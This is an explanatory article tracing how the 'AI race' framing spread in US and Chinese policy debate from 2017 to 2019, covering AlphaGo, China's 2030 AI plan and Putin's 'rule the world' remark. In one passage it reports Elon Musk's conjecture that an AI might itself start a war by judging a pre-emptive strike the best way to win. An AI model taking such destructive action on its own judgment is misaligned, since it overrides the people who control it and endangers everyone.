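# How the "AI race" and "AI arms race" framing spread in policy debate, 2017–2019

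## What "race", "arms race" and "frame" mean, and what was said before 2017

The phrase "AI race" describes artificial intelligence as a contest that one country or one company will win. Small circles of researchers and defence officials had talked this way for years, sometimes using the harsher phrase "AI arms race". Between 2017 and 2019, politicians, technology executives, authors and journalists took up the description, and it spread into general policy debate, mostly in the United States and mostly about China. People also invoked it in a dispute at Google over a Pentagon contract and in the founding of a US national commission on AI. Chinese officials and scholars replied to it, and a few researchers argued that talk of a race was itself dangerous because it could push developers to neglect safety.

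A good deal of the disagreement about the phrase comes from people using it for different things.

### Frames

A frame is a way of describing a subject that selects what matters about it and suggests what to do. For example, at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Chinese researchers made up 10 percent of the presenters in 2012 and 23 percent in 2017, while the American share fell from 41 percent to 34. One writer could report that China closed nearly two-thirds of the American lead in five years. Another could report that Chinese researchers now supply more than twice their earlier share of the work that everyone at the conference can learn from. Both reports are accurate, but the first encourages readers to speed up American research or restrict access to it, while the second encourages them to learn from Chinese research. The first also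 leaves out Britain, whose share grew proportionally faster than China's, from 5 percent to 13, because it describes a contest between only two countries.

Official documents contain both kinds of sentence. In October 2016, the Obama White House's National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which credited several AI breakthroughs to collaborative research across multiple countries. President Trump's foreword to a July 2025 AI policy, quoted in Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, contains the words "As our global competitors race to exploit these technologies".

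"Race" is a metaphor, and metaphors carry many frames. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, lists 49 frames for use on AI policy debates, starting from 685 metaphors in a linguistic database and checking the result against 82 earlier studies. Stone assumes that metaphors shape how people reason about policy. That is plausible, but a classification does not test it and cannot show how much the word "race" influenced anyone.

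### Four things "AI race" can mean

In its mildest sense, "race" means commercial rivalry. Companies compete for customers, engineers and investment, but several can prosper at once and the competition has no end point.

National economic competition is the same kind of competition, but between countries. Governments want the industry, and its wages and tax revenue, on their own soil. This competition is mostly not zero-sum, though it is easy to describe as if one side's gain were exactly the other's loss. For example, an American hospital that buys a good Chinese diagnostic program is better off for it.

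In military AI, relative position matters much more. Armed forces compete to put AI into weapons, intelligence work and command, and an advantage for one makes its opponent more vulnerable. This usage continues today. The Kroc Institute, a peace research centre at the University of Notre Dame, cites the strategy that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced in January 2026 to "accelerate America's military AI dominance", and questions whether an unrestrained contest would make anyone safer.

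The fourth meaning is a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. It is the only one of the four with anything like an end point. People who take it seriously often suppose that whoever builds AGI first could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to dominate all rivals. This usage is older than the policy debate. Brian Tomasik (2013), writing for a small research institute concerned with long-term risks, applied "AI arms race" to governments competing to build AGI, and already worried that publicising the idea might speed up the race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the precipice*, used the phrase for competition between development teams, whether or not states or weapons were involved. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection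 of papers from Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania policy centre, treats the United States and China as the competitors. Its contributors disagree over whether the greatest danger lies in the race itself or in the ambiguous period before AGI arrives.

Evidence for one of these races is not evidence for the others. The number of Chinese start-ups, for example, is weak evidence about Chinese drones. A treaty on autonomous weapons would affect only one of the four competitions.

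### Terms from the study of security

In an **arms race**, two or more states build up military power in response to each other, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before 1914. Both the buildup and the response are necessary, so two countries that spend heavily on arms for unrelated reasons are not in an arms race. Whether AI fits this definition is disputed. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, told Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that the United States and China are in an "adoption competition" instead.

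A **security dilemma** arises when one state takes steps it regards as defensive, another sees them as a threat and responds in kind, and both end up less secure. This can happen even if neither wants a war, because states can observe each other's weapons much more easily than each other's intentions.

**Securitization** means presenting an issue as a threat to national survival, so that exceptional measures seem justified. The term applies whether or not the threat is real. For example, student visas are ordinarily a matter for universities and consulates, but an official securitizes them by saying that admitting foreign students could help a rival country win a strategic contest.

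A **general-purpose technology** spreads through the whole economy and has many uses, both civilian and military. Electricity is the standard example. People don't speak of an "electricity arms race", even though every modern army depends on electricity, which is one reason some scholars find the term "arms race" odd for AI.

**Military-civil fusion** is the Chinese policy of sharing technology and resources between civilian organisations and the armed forces. Americans who favour the race frame often cite it as a reason to treat any Chinese AI laboratory as a potential military supplier. The US military also draws on private companies, mainly through contracts and partnerships.

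### How people talked before 2017

The best-known early use of "AI arms race" is in the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015). Researchers who wanted to prevent such a race released the letter on 28 July 2015, at the opening of an international AI conference. It concerned weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, such as an armed quadcopter that searches for people who fit a description. It did not cover cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones, because humans choose their targets.

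The signatories argued that if any major military power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, the others would follow. Because these weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no costly or scarce raw materials, they argued, every significant power could mass-produce them, and they would soon reach the black market, terrorists and dictators. The signatories asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They also worried that such weapons would turn the public against AI in general. A copy that the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2015) circulates gives a total of 20,171 signers, including 2,981 AI and robotics researchers, and lists Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signers. They named no country. In their account, any power could start the race, and they did not think humanity would gain from it.

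The phrase still had that sense in March 2017, when the Future of Life Institute (2017) published AI researchers' views on an arms race. One expected that international treaties would be necessary. Bart Selman of Cornell University said the race should be avoided, but that whether it *can* be avoided may be a much harder question.

In *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race*, the historian Edward Geist (2016) argued that the campaigners were too late because AI research and defence had been entangled for so long that the race was "already well under way". Geist also argued that a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover some of the riskiest military uses of AI, which don't select or engage targets. To manage the race, Geist proposed that researchers develop a security culture, watch the technology, and open informal talks with their counterparts abroad as groundwork for later arms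 control. Geist and the campaigners disagreed about timing and tactics, but both used "arms race" to refer to weapons, and both wanted restraint.

The Pentagon used a different term, "offset", which means making up for an opponent's strength with better technology and new ways of organising forces, instead of matching it tank for tank. *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015) laid out the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to preserve the American military lead. According to Work, the first offset, in the 1950s, used battlefield nuclear weapons against larger Soviet armies, and the second, from the 1970s, used precision-guided munitions. By 2015 Russia and China were close to matching those munitions, and Work proposed to get ahead again through AI and autonomy: learning machines, computer support for commanders, wearable aids for soldiers, teams of humans and unmanned vehicles,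 and semi-autonomous weapons hardened against cyberattack. At a public appearance covered in Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016), he said that advances in AI and autonomy would lead to a new era of "human-machine collaboration and combat teaming".

Work's 2015 speech anticipated the later debate in three ways. First, he described the "reemergence of great power competition" as probably the most stressing challenge of the period, two years before the White House adopted that language. Second, he said he was building a defence programme around what potential adversaries could do, "not necessarily intentions". Planning this way is prudent, but it is also how security dilemmas start. Third, he moved from the commercial meaning of "race" to the military one. He quoted a bank's advice to businesses that early adopters of smart machines would gain an advantage and laggards would lose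 competitiveness, and said the conclusion applied directly to the military competition.

Even so, Work usually spoke of "competition", and he did not expect anyone to win it for good. He warned against counting on a lasting advantage because commercial firms were driving AI, which would make it available to everybody. He was content to have "fast followers" as long as the United States was a fast leader. In October 2016, USNI News (2016), the news service of the US Naval Institute, still explained the strategy by reference to Russia and China as "pacing competitors".

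Elsewhere in the same government, AI was mainly a domestic subject. The National Science and Technology Council's October 2016 report dealt largely with public benefits, regulation, research, jobs, fairness and safety. It also recommended deeper exchange with foreign governments and researchers. In their covering letter, the president's science adviser and the chief technology officer called it "very unlikely" that machines would match broad human intelligence within 20 years, a forecast that gave little reason to talk of a race to AGI. The White House's December follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), dealt with workers, skills and how to share the gains.

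This era was only partly cooperative. The October report called for the government to monitor AI abroad for "early warning" of important changes, and it included American leadership and economic competitiveness among its foreign policy priorities. It listed past bilateral talks on AI with Japan, South Korea, Germany, Poland, the United Kingdom and Italy, but none with China.

### Great-power competition becomes the organising idea

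The Trump administration extended the Pentagon's language to the whole of government. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2017), released on 18 December, argued that American leaders had spent two decades assuming that trade and membership in international institutions would turn rivals into trustworthy partners, and that this assumption had mostly proved false. It said that "great power competition returned" and called China and Russia "revisionist powers", meaning states that want to change the international order in their favour. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2017 National Security Strategy*, an analysis for members of Congress, identified the renewed emphasis on great-power rivalry as the strategic context for the rest of the document.

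The White House gave AI itself little space, listing it with data science, encryption, gene editing and other emerging technologies to prioritise, and adding that it was progressing rapidly, "from self-driving cars to autonomous weapons". The passage's placement is more revealing than its length, because it sits in the chapter on prosperity and the pages after it treat ordinary research as something to defend against a rival. Those pages define a "National Security Innovation Base" that includes universities and private companies as well as national laboratories. To protect that base, the administration proposed tighter screening of foreign investment and said it would consider visa restrictions on science and engineering students from designated countries.

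The Department of Defense published its *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018) a month later, on 19 January 2018. In the summary's best-known sentence, the department called "inter-state strategic competition, not terrorism" the country's main security concern. Defense Secretary Jim Mattis instead used the phrase "great power competition", as Work had, in remarks that appear in Defense One's *Mattis* (2018). The department also counted AI among the technologies that would let the United States "fight and win the wars of the future", and promised to invest broadly in military uses of AI, including the rapid adoption of commercial breakthroughs.

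Officials did not present this as a call to fight. The White House wrote that competition "does not always mean hostility", and Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon official who briefed reporters, said it was "not a strategy of confrontation" (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018). But after January 2018, an official who wanted money or attention for AI could point to a national strategy in which China and Russia were the main problem and technology was one of the main fields of competition. The two strategies probably helped the race frame more in this way than through their few lines about AI.

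### Timeline, March 2016 to December 2019

- **March 2016:** AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beats the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go.
- **May 2017:** AlphaGo beats Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in the world, at Wuzhen in China.
- **July 2017:** China's State Council publishes the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aims at world leadership in AI by 2030.
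- **1 September 2017:** Vladimir Putin tells Russian students that whoever leads in AI will rule the world.
- **18 December 2017:** The White House releases the National Security Strategy.
- **19 January 2018:** Mattis releases the summary of the National Defense Strategy.
- **June 2018:** Google tells its staff that it will not renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone video. In the same month the British investor Ian Hogarth publishes the essay "AI Nationalism".
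- **August 2018:** Congress creates the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI).
- **September 2018:** Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google China, publishes the book *AI Superpowers*.
- **November 2019:** The NSCAI delivers its interim report.
- **December 2019:** Bloomberg publishes an explainer on the US–China technology rivalry under the title "Digital Cold War".

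## AlphaGo in China and the "Sputnik moment" account

The Western program AlphaGo's victories over Asia's best Go players probably sped up Chinese AI policy, but that policy was already under way before the games. The evidence that the games led to the Chinese government's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 comes largely from two unnamed professors. Many accounts of the AI race nonetheless begin with AlphaGo. According to these accounts, the defeats shocked China's leaders much as the Soviet satellite Sputnik had shocked Americans in 1957, and the government responded with the 2030 plan.

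### The matches in Seoul and Wuzhen

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. The rules are short, but the game has more possible positions than there are atoms in the known universe, which is why computers took much longer to beat top players at Go than at chess. Go originated in China about 2,500 years ago. It was one of the four arts of a Chinese gentleman, along with calligraphy, painting and the guqin, a stringed instrument, according to The Irish Times' *Computer wins first Go game but censorship leaves Chinese in dark*.

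DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014, trained AlphaGo on Go games between human experts and then on games against itself. In February 2016, Google DeepMind (2016) announced a five-game match, with $1 million in prize money, against Lee Sedol, the leading South Korean player of the previous decade. The match took place in Seoul from 9 to 15 March, and AlphaGo won four games to one. DeepMind's chief executive recorded in a match log that the last game stayed close until the end (Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*). Lee Sedol resigned that game after 280 moves.

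Huge numbers of people in China followed the match, though sources disagree about how many. Google reported at the time that "tens of millions" watched live streams there, and that a hashtag about the match drew 200 million page views on Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, though one person can account for many page views. A year later, Google put the number of people in China who watched online at 60 million (McDonald, 2017, *China blocks online broadcast of computer go match*). In an excerpt from *AI Superpowers*, the investor Kai-Fu Lee writes that the five games drew more than 280 million Chinese viewers, but he doesn't say whether this includes television or counts people again for each game they watched. He may have added up the audiences for each game, since 280 million over five games averages 56 million, which is close to Google's figure. This is only a guess, but it is a reason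 not to conclude that a fifth of China's population watched.

In May 2017, AlphaGo played Ke Jie, a 19-year-old from China and the world's top-ranked player, in Wuzhen, a town west of Shanghai. Google held the event with the Chinese Go Association and the provincial sports bureau, and Ke stood to win $1.5 million, according to Sixth Tone (2017). Chinese officials watched the first game alongside Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company, Alphabet (Fortune (2017)). Schmidt later chaired the US national commission on AI. Ke lost all three games. He lost the first by only half a point, but AlphaGo played to maximise its chance of winning, not its score, so the margin is weak evidence that the game was close.

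Hardly anyone in China could watch the games live. Three Chinese journalists told Quartz that the authorities had orally ordered their organisations not to broadcast the event, and one had also been told not to mention Google at all. A streaming company in Shanghai had already sent staff to Wuzhen and called them back when the order arrived on 19 May. A directive that leaked online extended the ban to live text commentary. Google streamed the games on YouTube, which China blocks, and a few Chinese sites got around the ban by copying the moves onto their own boards. McDonald still found brief press reports after the first game, but no television coverage, and a Fortune (2017) report on the second game described wide coverage in local and social media.

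The government never explained the ban. Google had closed its Chinese search engine in 2010 in a dispute over censorship and hacking. Reporters suspected that the ban stemmed from either that dispute or a fear that a heavy defeat would hurt national pride.

The blackout weakens the Sputnik comparison, because Americans in 1957 could watch the satellite cross the night sky and pick up its signals on the radio. Newsweek (2019) wrongly reported that Ke had lost "with most of China watching". If there was a mass shock, it came from Lee Sedol's defeat in Seoul in 2016, and Lee is Korean. The shock also did not last for everyone. In MIT Technology Review's *China's Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country's AI Future*, Jianlun Qian, a Go teacher in Wuzhen, described a sense of crisis after Lee's defeat. After Ke's, Qian was indifferent to the results and was thinking about how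 AI could help teachers.

### Chinese military researchers study the games

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) usually draws lessons from other countries' wars, but its early thinking about AI drew on a game, as the defence analyst Elsa Kania pointed out in *AlphaGo and Beyond* (2017), shortly after the Wuzhen match. Officers and military academics held high-level seminars on Lee Sedol's defeat. Less than three weeks after Lee's match, the journal *China Military Science* published a summary of a workshop on what it meant for command decisions.

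These researchers cared more about how AlphaGo had won than about the win itself. It had found tactics that no human player anticipated, in a game that rewards long-range planning. They inferred that AI could analyse a complex situation and choose a strategy at least as well as a commander could. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Kania describes a commentary in which the PLA's Joint Staff Department treated AlphaGo's victory as proof of AI's potential in operational command, war-gaming and decision support. Some PLA thinkers went further and expected combat to become too fast for human minds, which would make it a liability to keep people in control of every decision.

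AlphaGo's success at Go is weak evidence of how AI would perform in war. In Go, both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can practise on millions of games. A commander has none of these advantages. In *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania (2017) found that some PLA writers warned that AI was not "all powerful", and she found no settled theory among them of its use in war. She also found that PLA researchers were closely tracking the Pentagon's Third Offset Strategy, so they would have had good reason to study military AI even without AlphaGo, which gave them a vivid example that generals could easily follow.

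### The New Generation AI Development Plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, completed the New Generation AI Development Plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. It set goals for three dates, which appear here as in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017):

| By | China's standing in AI | Core AI industry | Related industries | Law and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
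| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory; world-leading in some technologies | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First AI laws; ability to assess and control AI security |
| 2030 | World-leading in theory, technology and applications | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws and ethical norms |

The sums are targets for industry output, not government budgets. The 2030 targets are about $150 billion for core AI and $1.5 trillion for related industries. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding 2018), an Oxford University study, estimated that meeting even the 2020 target for core AI would require the industry to grow tenfold in three years.

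Economic aims take up much of the plan. The State Council called AI a new engine of development for a country with an ageing population and an economy that had to restructure, and it listed uses in factories, hospitals, elder care, courts and city traffic. Companies were to choose the technical direction, while the government would plan, regulate and provide financial support. The State Council also acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers. Ding concluded that economic benefit was the main immediate force behind Chinese AI development.

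On security, the State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted China to build a first-mover advantage. In a paragraph on military-civil fusion, it asked research institutes, universities, companies and the arms industry to coordinate regularly, so that AI could support command decisions, war-gaming and defence equipment, and military technology could also reach civilian users. For domestic security, the Council wanted AI to help with video surveillance, biometric identification and criminal investigations, and expected AI to play an "irreplaceable role" in maintaining social stability.

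On ethics, they asked for rules that make AI systems traceable, a code of conduct for designers, stronger penalties for the abuse of data, and research into who is legally responsible when AI causes harm. They listed employment as a near-term risk and social ethics as a long-term one.

As part of international cooperation, the State Council invited foreign companies to open research centres in China and promised to take part in the global governance of AI, including work on common problems such as "robot alienation and safety supervision". It also encouraged Chinese companies to buy and invest in AI firms abroad. Not all Americans regarded this as cooperation, and by late 2017, as Kania noted in *Battlefield Singularity*, Chinese investment in Silicon Valley start-ups was adding to a debate in Washington about tighter screening.

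The plan describes a competition between nations, and China intended to lead it. But most of the plan is industrial policy, and it names no point after which countries that are behind can never catch up. A reader could quote the paragraph on international competition as evidence of a race, or nearly anything else in the plan as evidence of a development programme.

### Did AlphaGo cause the plan?

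On the day the State Council released its AI plan, Paul Mozur reported in the New York Times that two professors who had advised the government on AI described AlphaGo's defeat of Lee Sedol as a sort of Sputnik moment. Both said it had a profound impact on Chinese politicians, and they described it as opening the way for new funding. Mozur's report is preserved in AI Business' *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030* (2017).

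This is real evidence because the professors were well placed to know. It is also plausible, since South Korea's government responded to the same match by putting 1 trillion won into AI research. Kai-Fu Lee, who worked in Beijing's technology district, Zhongguancun, also supports it. He says China plunged into an AI "fever" overnight after the Seoul match, and that people in Zhongguancun took AlphaGo's victories as "both a challenge and an inspiration".

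Still, this account has less independent support than it seems to. Ding's study cites Mozur for the Sputnik remark, and Quartz credited the Times for its own story about a Chinese wake-up call, so the three count as one source. Kai-Fu Lee is independent of Mozur, but he mainly witnessed what investors and founders felt, not what the cabinet discussed. He also had a stake in the idea of a national awakening, because he ran a fund that invested in Chinese technology. He conceded that the excitement "didn't quite rival" the American reaction to Sputnik.

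The dates rule out the version in which Ke Jie's defeat in China produced the plan. Only the Seoul match came early enough that it could have influenced it. Ke lost his last game on 27 May 2017, and the State Council finished the plan six weeks later. In late May, a Times article excerpted in Slashdot's *Is China Outsmarting America in AI?* had already reported that China was preparing a new multibillion-dollar AI initiative and that two professors had advised on it.

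Chinese policy was already heading in this direction before the Seoul match. In 2015 Li Yanhong, the head of the search company Baidu, was lobbying for a state-backed "China Brain" project. That May, the government included robotics and intelligent manufacturing in Made in China 2025, its programme to upgrade industry. In May 2016, four government bodies issued a three-year AI plan that aimed at a market worth hundreds of billions of yuan. According to its opening lines, the plan was meant to implement the State Council's 2015 "Internet Plus" policy, although it looks like a response to AlphaGo because it came two months after Lee Sedol's defeat (*"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, CSET translation, Georgetown University).

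Another source of policy was the Chinese Academy of Engineering, whose members proposed a national programme called "AI 2.0". *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016) divided the idea into five technical areas: big data, crowd intelligence, cross-media, human-machine hybrids and autonomous systems. In February 2017 the government added AI 2.0 to its list of scientific megaprojects, which receive substantial funding. The State Council's goals for 2020 list the same five areas in almost the same words. The engineers probably supplied much of the plan's technical content, whatever first drew politicians' attention to AI.

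Then, in March 2017, Premier Li Keqiang mentioned AI for the first time in the government's annual work report, which officials and investors read closely for signs of what the leadership will support. AI therefore had the top leadership's attention two months before the Wuzhen match. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025) also dates the leadership's close attention to 2017. The work report came about a year after the Seoul match, which fits an accelerating policy process better than sudden alarm.

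Most of these steps came after the AlphaGo match in March 2016, so it could still have contributed to each of them. The American reports of October 2016 are a more serious rival explanation. Kania, in her Hoover essay, judges that the first steps towards a US strategy appear to have heightened Beijing's fear of falling behind, and Ding found that Chinese experts and officials used American AI strategy as a reference point. The State Council also justified a national effort, in a passage that does not mention Go, by writing that the "major developed countries" were adopting AI strategies to strengthen their competitiveness and security.

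The Obama White House had treated AI mainly as a domestic subject in its reports. If Kania is right, people in Beijing nonetheless took those reports as a sign that a rival was organising itself, and Americans then took the Chinese response the same way. That is how a security dilemma works, although much of what each side noticed here was published plans, not weapons.

Kania concludes that concern about Western AI, as demonstrated by AlphaGo, catalysed Chinese state support "to some extent". Ding calls the Seoul match one turning point. Both assessments are about right. China would very probably have had a national AI plan by about 2018 without AlphaGo, given its existing programmes and the number of other countries writing such plans. The match plausibly made the plan earlier and more ambitious, and it gave officials a simple, widely known reason for it.

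### From China's shock to American alarm

It isn't clear who first compared AlphaGo to Sputnik. The comparison appeared in Mozur's article of 20 July 2017, but the wording doesn't make clear whether it came from the professors or the reporter, and someone may have used it earlier. The comparison spread within days. Axios' *Sunday's technology stories* (2017) repeated it on 23 July under the headline "China declares AI war with U.S." On 3 August, an article on the website of CNAS (2017), the Washington defence think tank where Kania worked, presented AlphaGo as the second Sputnik.

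These pieces still described China as the country that had received the shock, but by November this had begun to change. A VentureBeat report from a CNAS conference, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, described US officials as having their own Sputnik moment over Chinese AI. In June 2018, Hartley (2018), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, asked whether China's progress was "a Sputnik Moment for the West". Also that month, Johnson (2018), in *China and the US are Racing to Develop AI Weapons*, moved from Ke Jie's defeat to an "increasingly worrisome arms race" within three sentences.

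The reversal was easy because the ending of the original story is well known. In Kai-Fu Lee's telling, as in the usual one, Sputnik frightened the United States into founding NASA and funding science education, and Americans landed on the Moon 12 years after the launch. An American told that China had just had its Sputnik moment could therefore infer that China was about to repeat what America did in the 1960s, and that America was now in the Soviet Union's position, ahead for the moment but due to lose. A writer for the Council on Foreign Relations used the analogy this way to support a warning about American technological leadership, as did a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center.

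The comparison with Sputnik is historically poor. Sputnik went up on a rocket designed to carry nuclear warheads across continents, so Americans had a military reason to be afraid. AlphaGo was a Go-playing program built by a company, not a hostile government, and Chinese sports officials had helped to stage the match in Wuzhen.

The phrase may have appealed partly because it suited investors as well as governments. For *This is China's Sputnik moment*, Meng (2023) examined Chinese policy documents and news reports and did fieldwork in Shenzhen and Guiyang. Meng argues that international capital and China's development-minded state came to talk about AI in similar terms, while practice varied with local economics and the people involved. Kai-Fu Lee uses this shared language when he describes the national awakening and the venture capital boom as one event. Meng studied only China, so the study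 can't explain why the phrase caught on in Washington.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and policymakers and business commentators widely called it a Sputnik moment, this time for the United States, according to American Affairs, which considered DeepSeek's technical advances overstated. R1 was released on the day President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, argued that the model proved Trump right, because the order had hampered American companies without regard to what China would do (Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*). Sacks was arguing for less regulation, whereas Washington had responded to the original Sputnik by concluding that the government should do much more.

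## Putin's remark of September 2017 and how it was quoted

Six weeks after China's State Council released its AI plan, Russian President Vladimir Putin spoke to schoolchildren about artificial intelligence and said, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the ..." He then warned against a monopoly and offered to share Russian technology. Writers on AI have quoted the sentence ever since. Russia was not a leader in AI, and many of those who quoted him were mainly interested in China.

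### The open lesson in Yaroslavl

Putin spoke on 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, at a national "open lesson" titled "Russia Focused on the Future" in Yaroslavl, a city northeast of Moscow. The Russian state-funded broadcaster RT reported that pupils and teachers at 16,000 schools took part by video link and that the total audience exceeded one million (*'Whoever leads in AI will rule the world'*). On the same trip, Putin was due to meet participants in a careers forum where the space agency Roskosmos, the nuclear company Rosatom and other large employers would advise gifted pupils (RIA News (2017), in *President of Russia*).

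The English text in the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) contains only Putin's opening remarks, which do not mention AI. He urged the pupils to choose a profession early and to outdo Russia's "competitors all over the world", adding that he did not mean enemies. He also conceded that some countries had technology and administrative tools "much more effective than ours". This was largely a careers talk, and speakers at such talks tend to exaggerate how much a field matters.

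The AI passage reached English readers through news reports, whose translations differ slightly. Taken together, RT's report and the Associated Press' *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler ...'* (2017) have him making five points:

- AI is the future "not only for Russia, but for all humankind".
- It brings "colossal opportunities", and also threats that are difficult to predict.
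- Whoever leads in it will rule the world.
- It would be "strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position".
- If Russia becomes the leader, it will share its know-how with the entire world, as it does with nuclear technology.

Putin also predicted that drones would fight future wars, and that a side whose drones had been destroyed would have "no other choice but to surrender". The Associated Press did not report him connecting the drones to AI. The Quartz article *Vladimir Putin sees global monopolies and drone wars within artificial intelligence* made that link, describing the drones as "ostensibly controlled by artificial intelligence".

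In context, Putin said the leader could rule the world to explain the warning that followed, that nobody should have a monopoly. The warning doesn't show that he was being generous. Russia shares its nuclear technology largely by selling power stations, which earns money and ties the buyers to Russian suppliers. A country that is behind also gives up nothing by promising to share a lead it doesn't have, and it has good reason to oppose another country's monopoly. In the parts that people usually leave out, Putin sounds less like he is announcing a bid for supremacy and more like he is worried that another country will get there first.

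### From "whoever" to "the nation"

The first reports included most of what Putin had said, for readers who went past the headline. Both the Associated Press and RT included his warning about monopoly and his offer to share. *Putin*, Wang's report for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, drew on the Associated Press and included both points, as well as his comments about drones.

On the day of the lesson, a writer for the trade publication AIwire noted that by "leader" Putin presumably meant a company, a country or a region such as the European Union (AIwire's *Putin* (2017)). Some headlines and summaries, however, mentioned only a country. The opening paragraph of Fox Business' *Russia's Putin* has him predicting that "the country that masters artificial intelligence technology" will also be the "leader in military might", a phrase that appears in none of the translations. The Jakarta Post's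 *Elon Musk voices concern on AI's potential to cause World War III* (2017) records that by 4 September the headline at the technology site The Verge referred to "the nation that leads in AI".

"Country" is a reasonable reading, since Putin went on to talk about what Russia would do if it led, but it narrowed a sentence that could also have applied to a company such as Google. The word "race" has less support, because Putin does not mention one in any of the translations. Political Wire's *Putin Says Whoever Leads AI Will Rule World* (2017), citing The Verge, described him as joining a war of words over "the international race to develop artificial intelligence".

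At least one journalist objected to the coverage at the time. In *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, Meyer (2017) wrote for Fortune that "more excitable outlets" had reported Putin as saying that Russia would use AI to take over the world, which was "not quite what he said". Meyer pointed to Putin's line about monopoly and compared it with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's fear that one project could pull so far ahead so quickly that no rival could catch up. The comparison is generous, because nothing in the reports suggests that Putin was thinking about superhuman AI.

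### Elon Musk's reply

Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX and had signed the 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons, responded on Monday 4 September. He posted a link to The Verge's story and wrote "It begins". In a second post he named China, Russia and, soon, every country strong in computer science, and wrote that "competition for AI superiority at national level" was, in his opinion, the most likely cause of a third world war. In a third, he added that an AI might start the war instead of a country's leaders, if it decided that a pre-emptive strike was the most likely way to win. Mediaite's *Elon Musk Thinks 'Competition for AI Superiority' Is 'Most Likely' Cause of ...* (2017) reproduces the posts in order. North Korea had tested a nuclear bomb the day before, and Musk wrote that it "should be low on our list of concerns for civilizational existential risk" (TurnTo23's *Elon Musk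 predicts World War III*).

Musk gave no argument for ranking AI competition above every other cause of war, so the posts are evidence of little beyond his own fears. But he listed China first, although the news was about Russia. And while Putin had talked about what the leader in AI would gain, Musk wrote about the danger of competing for the lead, which was closer to the worry in the 2015 letter.

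On 5 September an opinion article attributed the same view to both men in its headline, "Putin and Musk are right: Whoever masters AI will run the world" (CNAS's *Putin and Musk are right* (2017)), though Musk's posts had not said that. Its author, who had also written a report on AI for Harvard's Belfer Center, argued that Putin had only said more frankly what security leaders in the United States, China and elsewhere increasingly believed. Soon afterwards WIRED ran an article on a "new global arms race" in AI that opened with Putin giving pupils "tips on planetary domination" (CSUN's *AI Fuels New Global Arms Race* (2017), a university blog's excerpt).

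### An opening line for policy papers

Over the next two years, the sentence became a standard way to begin a paper on AI and world politics. In April 2018, the US Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* quoted it in the introduction. The report first described China's plan to take the lead in AI by 2030. It then said that "less than two months later" Putin "publicly announced Russia's intent to pursue AI technologies", quoted his sentence as proof, and mentioned Musk next. The January 2019 edition kept the pairing of China's plan with Putin's sentence and followed it with the US National Defense Strategy.

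The paraphrase is misleading. Placed directly after the Chinese plan, Putin's sentence looks like a similar declaration by a second government. The State Council had published a detailed industrial policy, while Putin had made a remark to schoolchildren. In the news reports of the lesson, he announced no programme, and Russian companies were already working on military AI.

*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, published in the Texas National Security Review in May 2018, opens with a longer quotation that includes Putin's mention of threats. It credits him with bringing AI out of laboratories and "the basement of the Pentagon" to the forefront of international politics. This gives him too much credit, since Robert Work had promoted military AI in public speeches since 2015 and China's AI plan had made headlines in July 2017.

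Putin's remark could also introduce an argument against the race frame. *Artificial intelligence and the future of geopolitics*, a commentary from about late 2018 by the Washington think tank Brookings, begins with Putin and calls his view an assessment that "would be unwise to ignore". It then argues that AI is not a zero-sum game, because Chinese investment does not stop Americans from investing too. Russia appears only once more, after Japan and South Korea in a list of governments that support AI. This is a reason not to infer too much from how often people quoted the remark, since some of them probably just wanted a good opening sentence.

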